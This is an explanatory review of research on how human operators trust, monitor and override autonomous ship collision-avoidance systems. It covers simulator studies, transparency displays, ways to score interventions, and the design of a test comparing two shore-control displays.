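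Trust in a particular system seems to depend heavily on the first few encounters. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, studied 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them students, using a system from the equipment maker Wärtsilä that suggests changes of course or speed and can show on the chart how a manoeuvre would play out. Each navigator took part in three simulated encounters between three ships, some with the system and some without, and then joined a group interview.

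Navigators strongly criticised the system and soon disregarded it when its suggestions early in an encounter differed from their own plan. When early suggestions matched their plan, they tolerated later mismatches. They were judging the system by whether it agreed with them, which is a weak test of reliability. A navigator and a computer that use the same faulty track can choose the same bad turn, and a suggestion that differs from the navigator's plan may be the better one.

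Several participants called the system a "black box" and wanted to know how it produced its suggestions, but they also worried about information overload. Some expected certain colleagues to take shortcuts. No participant started with a negative attitude to decision support, and all the encounters took place in calm weather and good visibility. The interviews show how navigators talk about trust, but they did not measure how often navigators would follow a bad suggestion.

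Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, reached a similar conclusion about timing using a computer model, in which an early fault reduced trust more than a later fault of the same size. They tested part of the model on 30 people supervising simulated autonomous ships. After a malfunction, participants' trust in the system and their rating of its reliability fell significantly, and they changed how they monitored the system. This loss of trust is appropriate if the malfunction reveals a common weakness, but an overreaction if it was a one-in-a-thousand event.

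Song and colleagues measured how trust changed during a single crossing encounter. In a simulator, 26 seafarers watched a bulk carrier avoid a container ship approaching from starboard. The seafarers believed that the carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator was secretly steering it. In different runs, the carrier turned to port, or to starboard early, at the usual time or at the last moment. After each run, participants rated their trust at five stages of the encounter.

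Trust rose during routine sailing, dropped sharply when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. Starboard turns at the usual time led to more trust than port turns, which is consistent with the COLREGs. Very early and very late turns both reduced trust, although an early turn leaves more room for error. Operators may therefore be tempted to override a ship that turns early, and a label such as "Early turn: leaves room for target 2" might help prevent this.

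The stage of the encounter, the manoeuvre and the participants' backgrounds together explained 34 per cent of the variation in trust. Other differences between individuals explained a further 43 per cent, so the same display will leave some operators too trusting and others too suspicious. Song and colleagues also found that ratings of the system's competence grouped separately from feelings of safety, which fits the distinction between overall and situational trust. But only the safety question was worded negatively ("How much do you feel unsafe"), and questionnaire items often separate for that reason alone. The experiment measured how much participants trusted the ship, but it could not test whether they would have stopped a bad plan, because they could not intervene and every run avoided a collision.

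To stop a mistaken turn, an operator first has to notice a fault. *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Chan, 2024), a doctoral thesis, combined a survey of 100 people, 16 interviews, and simulator studies with 50 and 60 participants. Seafarers had difficulty recognising and diagnosing faults in the automation. Recognising a fault may be enough to stop a turn, but the operator needs a diagnosis to know what else to distrust. If the heading sensor is faulty, for example, the labels on the video and the positions of radar targets may also be wrong. Chan studied officers on a ship's bridge, who can check by looking out of the window. An operator ashore would probably find diagnosis harder.

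### Whether transparency improves calibration

The best argument for transparency is that when faults are rare, operators learn too slowly from experience which plans to distrust. An operator who can see how the software reached a plan may catch a bad one the first time it occurs.

Some experiments support this. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies. In three of the six where people responded to an agent's proposals, greater transparency made them better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. No study in the review found that it made decisions less accurate. In a study by Mercado and colleagues that Bhaskara describes, people correctly accepted 87 per cent of an agent's good recommendations when they could see its reasoning, 11 percentage points more than when they saw only the basic plan. Also showing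 the agent's uncertainty raised this only to 89 per cent. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that greater transparency improved accuracy, speed and trust.

The argument against giving reasons is that they may make every plan look better, including the bad ones. The operator then moves from the first row of the table above to the second, overriding fewer plans and missing twice as many bad ones. Ranjan and colleagues report that, of the 14 car studies that tested how explanations affect trust, five found a clear increase, two found an increase that depended on timing or perceived risk, and seven found no significant effect. None found a decrease, so if the systems sometimes deserved less trust, their explanations did not convey it. In one study in the 17-study review, airline pilots checked proposed plans less when the system was more transparent, which saves time but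 removes a safeguard when the plan is bad.

Wright's experiments, some of which Bhaskara reviews, show that one extra detail can encourage complacency. Participants guided a convoy and accepted or rejected route changes that an agent recommended. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. When participants knew little else about the route, the reason discouraged complacency, but adding the age encouraged it again. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The reason then made little difference, but the age still encouraged complacency. Wright attributed this to ambiguity, because participants could not tell what an hour-old report meant for the recommendation.

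An ROC display needs to show the age of its data and whether the data is too old for the operator to rely on the plan. If it shows only "Radar data 40 seconds old", the operator has the same problem as Wright's participants. A better message is "Radar data 40 seconds old, limit 10: do not rely on this plan", which includes the limit and the consequence of exceeding it.

The favourable experiments counted correct decisions, while most of the car studies measured how much people trusted the system. Trust ratings are also inconsistent. In Mercado's study, they rose only when the agent showed its uncertainty, but in another study that Bhaskara reviews, they rose when the agent showed its reasoning and not when it showed its uncertainty. The claim that transparency helps people judge proposals is therefore fairly well supported, but it is much less clear that transparency matches their trust to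 the system's reliability.

Neither finding transfers easily to ships. The 17-study review contained no ship studies and excluded trust from its outcomes, and 12 of the studies used people who were not experts in the task. Saghafian and colleagues looked at the maritime sector, but their eight papers concern design principles more broadly. Madsen and colleagues observed passive decisions among students and navigators, which is a further reason for caution.

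Designers can ask whether a piece of information would look different if the plan were bad. Sensor status passes this test if it shows that a camera has broken, and so does a radar picture that marks every target the planner uses. The message "Rule 15 applies" fails because it reads the same whether or not the software has detected a nearby yacht. Such information can still help an operator understand the plan, but it should be less prominent.

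### Ways to calibrate trust

Designers can also try to calibrate trust more directly. Few of these methods seem to have had a proper test with ship operators.

| Method | Example | Tests with seafarers |
|---|---|---|
| State limits by situation | "In this sea, small boats without AIS may appear only within 1 mile" | Apparently none |
| Show the track record | "Fog: 68 of the last 100 plans were sound" | Apparently none |
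| Ask for a judgement first | The operator picks "starboard", "port", "slow" or "hold" before seeing the plan | Apparently none |
| Show details on demand | A "Why not…?" button beside the plan | Partly: navigators have compared more and less detailed displays |
| Practise with faults | Recorded encounters in which the software has missed a target | Partly: Chan tested how well seafarers find faults |

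Driving research gives some support for showing **limits by situation**. In one study reported by Ranjan and colleagues, drivers who had learned about an automated car's limitations reacted faster and steered more safely when it failed to act. Aylward's participants also wanted clear information about what the system could and could not do. The display should show a limit only when it applies, because operators will soon stop noticing a permanent list of 20 warnings. The maker also needs to test the system enough in each condition to know where its limits are.

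**A track record** must count how many plans were sound, not how many the operator accepted. The operator with 70 per cent sensitivity and specificity accepts only 680 of the 1,000 manoeuvres although 950 are good, so an acceptance rate would make the software look much worse than it is. A small sample also makes the record imprecise. If 68 of 100 plans in fog were sound, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 76 per cent. A software update may also make the record obsolete. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, feedback intended to calibrate people's trust did not make their decisions more accurate or add to the benefit of transparency. A company with a limited budget should therefore improve the plan display first.

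Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the system's plan prevents them from simply agreeing with the screen and records what they would have done unaided. But it takes time, which an operator in the fjord doesn't have, and it would interrupt someone who supervises five ships, so a centre could ask in one open-water encounter out of ten. Asking first would also make disagreements more obvious. The navigators in Aylward's study lost confidence in the system after early mismatches, so the display should explain any difference immediately. Even when the operator and the software agree, both may be wrong about a yacht that neither has detected.

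Showing details only on request saves reading time, but operators who trust the ship too much are the least likely to open them. This is another reason to keep the sensor status on the main screen. The centre could also record how often operators open the details, so that a supervisor can ask why someone never does so in fog.

**Practice with faulty plans** gives operators experience they rarely get in normal work. If one plan in 1,000 is bad and an operator sees ten plans per watch, they will meet a bad one about once in 100 watches. A weekly exercise with ten recorded encounters, two of them faulty, would show them about 100 a year. An instructor could also show them what the ship would have done if they hadn't intervened, which they can't see after overriding a real plan.

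In Poornikoo and colleagues' model, early faults could lower trainees' trust in the software more than they should, so it may be better to start the exercises with encounters it handles well. Trainees should also know that faults are far more common in the exercises than at sea, or they may start overriding the software too often. Chan recommends adding behavioural training to officers' education. Instructors could score recognition and diagnosis separately, because an operator who stops every bad turn but blames the wrong sensor will go on trusting the faulty one.

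## Testing the interface in a simulator

Testers can use recorded encounters with planted faults to evaluate a display, and trainers can use them to teach operators. Supervised autonomous ships suit these tests better than ships that people steer, because every run of an encounter is identical until the operator intervenes. A tester can therefore show 20 people the same traffic and the same bad plan and compare what they do.

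### Setting up the encounters

The most complete published procedure comes from an experiment based on ferry traffic in Storfjord, in western Norway. Two of the three researchers behind the 2023 study by Madsen and colleagues published it in 2024. With a few additions, the steps are:

1. Choose the encounters, preferably from recorded traffic. The Storfjord researchers took eight from a set of 1,010 ferry crossings.
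2. Ask several experts, working separately, whether the operator should intervene in each encounter, and by when.
3. Make some of the ship's plans faulty, and base some of the faults on vessels the ship has failed to detect.
4. Fix how much warning the operator gets.
5. Recruit operators, let them practise, and give each of them the encounters in a different random order.
6. Record whether and when they intervene, and measure their situation awareness and workload.
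7. Interview them about their reasons.

The experts' verdicts define the right answers, so the tester has to collect them before the first run. *Towards Automated Performance Assessment for Maritime Navigation* notes that research has found limits to how reliably experts mark people's performance in simulators. Under the Storfjord procedure, the experts can replay each encounter, and the tester drops any on which they disagree. Some agreement is due to chance, since three experts who guessed would all agree on a quarter of the encounters. A tester should therefore publish how many encounters the experts considered and how many they disagreed on. Dropping the disputed encounters also makes the test easier than the job, because an operator probably needs the most help where experts disagree.

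The interface can be tested without a working collision avoidance system. In the Norwegian simulator, an experienced navigator drew each manoeuvre in advance, and the autopilot followed it unless the participant took over. This method is cheap and gives the tester exact control over any fault in the planned manoeuvre.

If a simulated fault involves a vessel the ship has missed, another run should include a similar vessel that the ship has detected and will pass safely. For example, if yachts appear in the crossing encounter only when the ship has failed to detect them, participants will soon learn to take over whenever they see a yacht.

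The Storfjord participants had between one and two minutes from the alert until the ship began its manoeuvre. The researchers chose this as a compromise, because an earlier alert is based on a less accurate prediction and leads to more false alarms. The length of notice can affect which display performs best. A display with a lot to read may do badly with 30 seconds' notice and well with two minutes', so a fair comparison tests each display with both.

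### Asking operators what they know

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures awareness by stopping the simulator without warning and asking questions. *Assessment of Situational Awareness in Relation to Advanced Navigation Systems* (Mahadevan, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs SAGAT on a ship simulator. The simulation freezes at a preset moment, and the participant turns away from the bridge and answers from memory on another screen, using a chart for some of the answers. The software works out the correct answers from the simulator's data, because each navigator steers differently and so ends up in a slightly different situation. Participants also state how confident they are in each answer, which separates those who know that they have lost track from those who don't.

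For a supervised ship, half the questions should be about the software. In the crossing encounter, own ship plans to turn two minutes after the alert. If the simulator freezes after one minute, the questions might be these:

| Level of awareness | About the traffic | About the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceiving | Where is the target? (045°, 3.7 miles) | Which vessels has the ship detected? (the target, not the yacht) |
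| 2. Understanding | Which ship must give way? (own ship) | What does the ship intend to do? (give way) |
| 3. Foreseeing | What is the CPA if neither ship turns? (zero) | When will own ship turn, and how will it pass the target? (in one minute; astern, at 0.9 miles) |

Mahadevan and colleagues tried their software on 20 nautical students and 20 navigators with at least five years' experience, in sessions of about three and a half hours. An experimenter carried out the participants' steering orders so that skill with the controls would not affect the results. The procedure ran smoothly, but the publication omits the awareness scores, so readers can't tell whether the scores distinguish experienced navigators from students, a basic check of the method.

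One objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory, while an operator ashore can look at the screen again. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) keeps the display visible and times the answers. Gregor (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust*, used SPAM in the Arctic container ship trial, which compared three levels of immersion. Gregor recorded how long participants took to accept a question, how long they took to answer it and whether they were right. Slow acceptance suggests that the person is busy. Participants used all three displays, in balanced orders. They preferred the least immersive display, although there were signs that they had better awareness with the middle one. The most immersive display caused more motion sickness.

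Timed questions suit an ROC because a display is at fault if the operator needs 15 seconds to find a fact on it. But asking "Has the ship detected the yacht?" also alerts the operator to the yacht. The tester should therefore not ask questions of either kind during runs when counting interventions.

Operators use workload scales to rate how hard they had to work. The most common is NASA's Task Load Index, which has six ratings from 0 to 100 for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The raw version, which Gregor used, averages them without weights. The average can hide important differences, since two displays can both score 50 even if one scores 80 for time pressure and the other 45. A low score isn't always good, because operators who become passive in their decisions, as some did in the 2025 experiment by Madsen and colleagues, may report a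 low workload.

### Counting right and wrong interventions

Each run ends in one of four ways. A true positive (TP) is a necessary intervention made in time, and a false negative (FN) is a necessary one that the operator made too late or not at all. A false positive (FP) is a needless intervention, and a true negative (TN) is a good plan left alone. From the totals,

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

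In the Storfjord experiment, seven navigators each supervised an 80-metre container ship through all eight encounters, for a total of 56 runs. They could see the ship's plan only on a chart.

By coincidence, the true positives equalled the true negatives, and the false positives equalled the false negatives. An intervention was therefore needed in exactly 28 runs, the participants intervened 28 times, and sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were all the same. At least seven of the interventions were unnecessary, five of them in a single encounter and at least two more by one participant who took over almost every time. All three measures can therefore be no higher than 21 out of 28, or 75 per cent.

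The candidates behaved very differently. Candidate 1 intervened in seven encounters and candidate 4 in only two. The table compares them with two people who ignore the display.

| Operator | Interventions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 7 of 8 | 100% | 25% | 63% |
| Candidate 4, if both were necessary | 2 of 8 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Always intervenes | 8 of 8 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
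| Never intervenes | 0 of 8 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Candidate 4, who let at least half the bad plans through, can score higher on accuracy than candidate 1, who stopped them all. Accuracy also depends on the share of plans that are bad. If only one plan in 20 were bad, an operator who never intervened would score 95 per cent. A test of a safety display should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

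### What went wrong in Storfjord

The participants did well in simple traffic and worse as it became more complex. All seven correctly took over in one encounter. In another, five took over although the experts saw no need, so accuracy was 0.29. In that encounter, a ferry that should have held its course gave way to a larger cruise ship, so the participants had to interpret another vessel's breach of the rules as well as their own ship's plan.

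Two of the five needless interventions led to a close-quarters situation. The navigators responsible didn't notice, and told interviewers afterwards that their actions and awareness had been adequate. Without the simulator's records, the interviewers would have counted both runs as successes.

Other needless interventions were less worrying. Several participants took over only because they wanted to carry out the ship's manoeuvre at once. The scoring treats this as an error, although they agreed with the ship. Porathe's sketch has a button that starts the planned action immediately. A test that included such a button could count impatience separately from disagreement.

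Participants who said they understood the ship's reasoning were no more accurate than those who said they didn't. This is a good reason not to judge a display by asking people whether they understand it. It is weaker evidence that understanding makes no difference, because the experiment had only seven participants. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link.

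These seven navigators were very probably the students in the 2023 study. Both experiments used seven people, eight encounters, the same ferry data and at least a minute's notice, and in both, half the plans were poor. Neither publication says the participants were the same, and one calls them second-year deck officers while the other calls them senior-year students. Even so, counting the two results as independent would be a mistake.

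In the 2023 questionnaire, participants rated their understanding of the ship's suggestions at 59 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with individual ratings from 21 to 78. They rated their understanding of how the ship built its picture of the traffic at 40, and their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 44. When the interviewers invited them to draw a better display, four asked for the COLREGs rule behind the manoeuvre and three for marks on the vessels the ship had taken into account.

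If the experiments were the same, none of the poor plans would have led to a collision, so a "necessary" intervention meant only that a better manoeuvre existed. The sensitivity figure then measures how readily people improve on a mediocre plan, and they might be much better at stopping a dangerous one.

### Decision support switched on and off

The Storfjord experiment had one display, so it can't show whether another would have helped. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, compared operators with and without a decision support system. Their 32 participants were gamers or navigators. They supervised one or three vessels, watching passively for 5 or 30 minutes, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to act. Each participant dealt with two events. In the first, the automation detected a problem and handed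 over control, and in the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take over.

Performance was worse without decision support. Operators also did worse with three vessels and with less time.

Veitch and colleagues used a factorial design, which varies several conditions at once. Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If half the participants had decision support, the results from all 32 can be used for that comparison and for the other four. Five separate experiments with groups of the same size would need 160 people.

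The design is less good at showing when decision support helps most, because each combination of two conditions has only about eight people. In a preprint with the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that skill and decision support together affected performance, to the gamers' advantage, but according to the abstract of the final article, neither group outperformed the other. A designer should rely on the overall benefit and be wary of claims about who gains more.

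The order of the two events was also fixed, so any difference between handing over and taking over may be partly due to practice. A company can't use a comparison between having decision support and having none to decide which of two support displays to buy.

### NTNU's laboratory and recent trials

A bridge simulator can test a plan display, but not the operator's whole desk. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built its Shore Control Lab in Trondheim to test the whole desk. The lab's *Designing safer maritime operations from shore* describes a full-scale environment for testing interfaces, workflows and tools for controlling vessels from land. Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), presents the lab as a prototype of a complete control centre, where simulations test the interface and the supervisor's role.

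The lab can also connect to the small ferry milliAmpere1 in the harbour basin outside. For *Foundation models on the bridge*, five people chosen from within the organisation overrode the real vessel from Prometheus, the lab's cockpit with the 225° display. The moderators asked them to imagine being a captain in charge of ten ferries and gave only neutral prompts during the task. This method, a cognitive walkthrough, works well for finding labels that people misread but poorly for measuring speed, because talking through a decision slows it down.

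The designers of Prometheus used usability tests and biometric measurements to improve the interface, and the Ocean Autonomy Cluster reports that the interface's features together reduced operators' mental load. Testing the features together improves a prototype quickly, but doesn't separate the effect of the wide screen from the effect of the sound. A buyer who can afford only one of them needs a test that changes one feature at a time.

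More direct comparisons may follow. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Students showcase next-generation shore control solutions at NTNU Shore Control Lab* describes a master's project on an interface for supervising a fleet. NTNU's *ROC & human factors* describes a plan to test prototypes with end users in the university's simulator centre in Ålesund and aboard the research vessel Gunnerus. Running the same test in both places could show whether the display that works best in the simulator also works best at sea.

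Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues write in *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that research on cooperation between people and autonomous ships is still at an early, exploratory stage. The trials of 2025 and 2026 mostly fit that description. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* had four participants, and two reviewers assessed Yang's ferry workstation. No ROC study from those years seems to have compared two complete workstations by how many bad plans operators stopped on each.

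### What a small sample can show

If five of seven operators stop a bad plan, the observed rate is 71 per cent, but the true rate among similar operators could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 96 per cent. This range is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which contains the rates at which a result of five out of seven would be unsurprising. The interval narrows slowly as the number of operators grows.

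| Operators who stop the plan | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 71% | 29–96% |
| 10 of 14 | 71% | 42–92% |
| 20 of 28 | 71% | 51–87% |
| 50 of 70 | 71% | 59–82% |

Even the Storfjord encounter in which all seven participants correctly took over is compatible with a true rate of 59 per cent.

Several runs by one person give less information than the same number of runs by different people, because someone who distrusts the ship in one encounter will probably distrust it in the next. If one person's runs are moderately correlated (0.2), 56 runs by seven people give about as much information as one run each by 23 people.

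Small groups are good at finding serious faults. If a label misleads one operator in three, the chance that at least one of seven will misread it is 94 per cent. Seven people are enough to improve a prototype, but not to choose between two good ones. Splitting a small sample makes comparisons even less reliable. In the master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, 13 participants formed three groups of four or five, which monitored one, three or six vessels.

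Some studies have used larger samples. The transparency experiment in Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, had 34 navigators. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) examined how 60 seafarers in a full bridge simulator recognised and diagnosed an autopilot failure.

### How a test differs from a watch

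Many of these experiments used students because they are easier to recruit than working captains. Students may be quicker than experienced navigators with new software but slower to recognise an unusual encounter, so a display that suits them may not suit those navigators. Testers who have to use students can include some licensed navigators and check whether both groups perform better with the same display.

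The Storfjord participants were used to simulators but had never worked with this kind of system, and the researchers acknowledge that experience might change the results. A new display may look worse than it is because people are still learning it, or better because they find it interesting. Testing the participants again after a month of practice would show which.

Boredom is hard to detect in short simulator sessions. Veitch and colleagues found that the longer monitoring period, 30 minutes, affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Thirty minutes is a small part of an eight-hour watch, so this doesn't show that operators stay alert through a quiet night.

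Participants also know that a test contains faults. In Storfjord, half the plans were poor, and anyone who noticed this would check every plan carefully. At sea, where one plan in 1,000 may be bad, operators will check less. Sensitivity measured in a simulator is therefore probably higher than it would be at sea, although a comparison between two displays is less affected because participants bring the same suspicion to both.

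A bridge simulator gives the operator a better view than many ROCs would. Madsen and colleagues told their students that they were in an ROC, but gave them a 120° view, radar, two electronic charts and the ship's own controls. The students didn't have to deal with compressed video, a delayed link or a second ship that needed attention. Zhang and colleagues recommend scenarios with degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers. The simplest way to include these is to connect the simulator to the actual ROC desk and degrade the data before it reaches the desk.

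### A test that could separate two displays

A company could test whether to mark every target that the planner uses by comparing two displays in a simulator. Display A shows the planned track, its timing, the sensor status and the radar picture. Display B adds the marks, so a yacht that the ship has missed appears as an unmarked radar echo. The Storfjord researchers suggest a similar comparison for future work.

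In the obvious experiment, each participant uses one display and sees one bad plan. If operators stop 60 per cent of bad plans with display A and 80 per cent with display B, the company needs about 82 navigators per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and few companies could find 164 in total.

The test is much more efficient if every participant uses both displays and meets several faults with each. It could have 24 licensed navigators, each attending two sessions on different days. Half start with display A and half with display B. Each session has 18 encounters of about five minutes. In six, the ship has failed to detect a vessel that makes its plan dangerous. Two have another fault, such as an unnecessary turn across another ship's bow, so that participants don't search only for marks missing from the display. The other ten plans are good. Participants also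 look after four simulated ships from the same desk, so they come to each encounter from other work.

Each encounter needs a second version of equal difficulty for the other session. The tester can make one by rotating the chart and changing the ships' names, but not by mirroring the chart, because that would move a target from starboard to port and reverse which ship must give way. Half the participants should see each version with display A and half with display B, so that if one version turns out to be harder, it affects both displays equally.

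The main measure, fixed in advance, is sensitivity to the missed vessels. If the benefit of the marks varies between people by about 15 percentage points (one standard deviation), the interval for an observed improvement from 60 to 80 per cent would be roughly 7 to 33 points. That would be enough to choose B, provided specificity doesn't fall much. The test can measure a change in specificity only to within about 10 points, so a company worried about needless overrides would need to add more good plans.

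Participants will still expect faults. To reduce this problem, the tester can begin the first session with a quiet 40-minute watch in which the ship fails to detect a single yacht near the end, before telling participants that the ship can be wrong. The tester should explain the deception afterwards. This works only once per person, so the test compares 12 people using A with 12 using B. Even if ten stopped the ship with B and only five with A, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The company therefore can't choose a display from the quiet watch alone, but if most participants miss the yacht with B too, it will know that the marks work mainly for people who are already looking for a fault.
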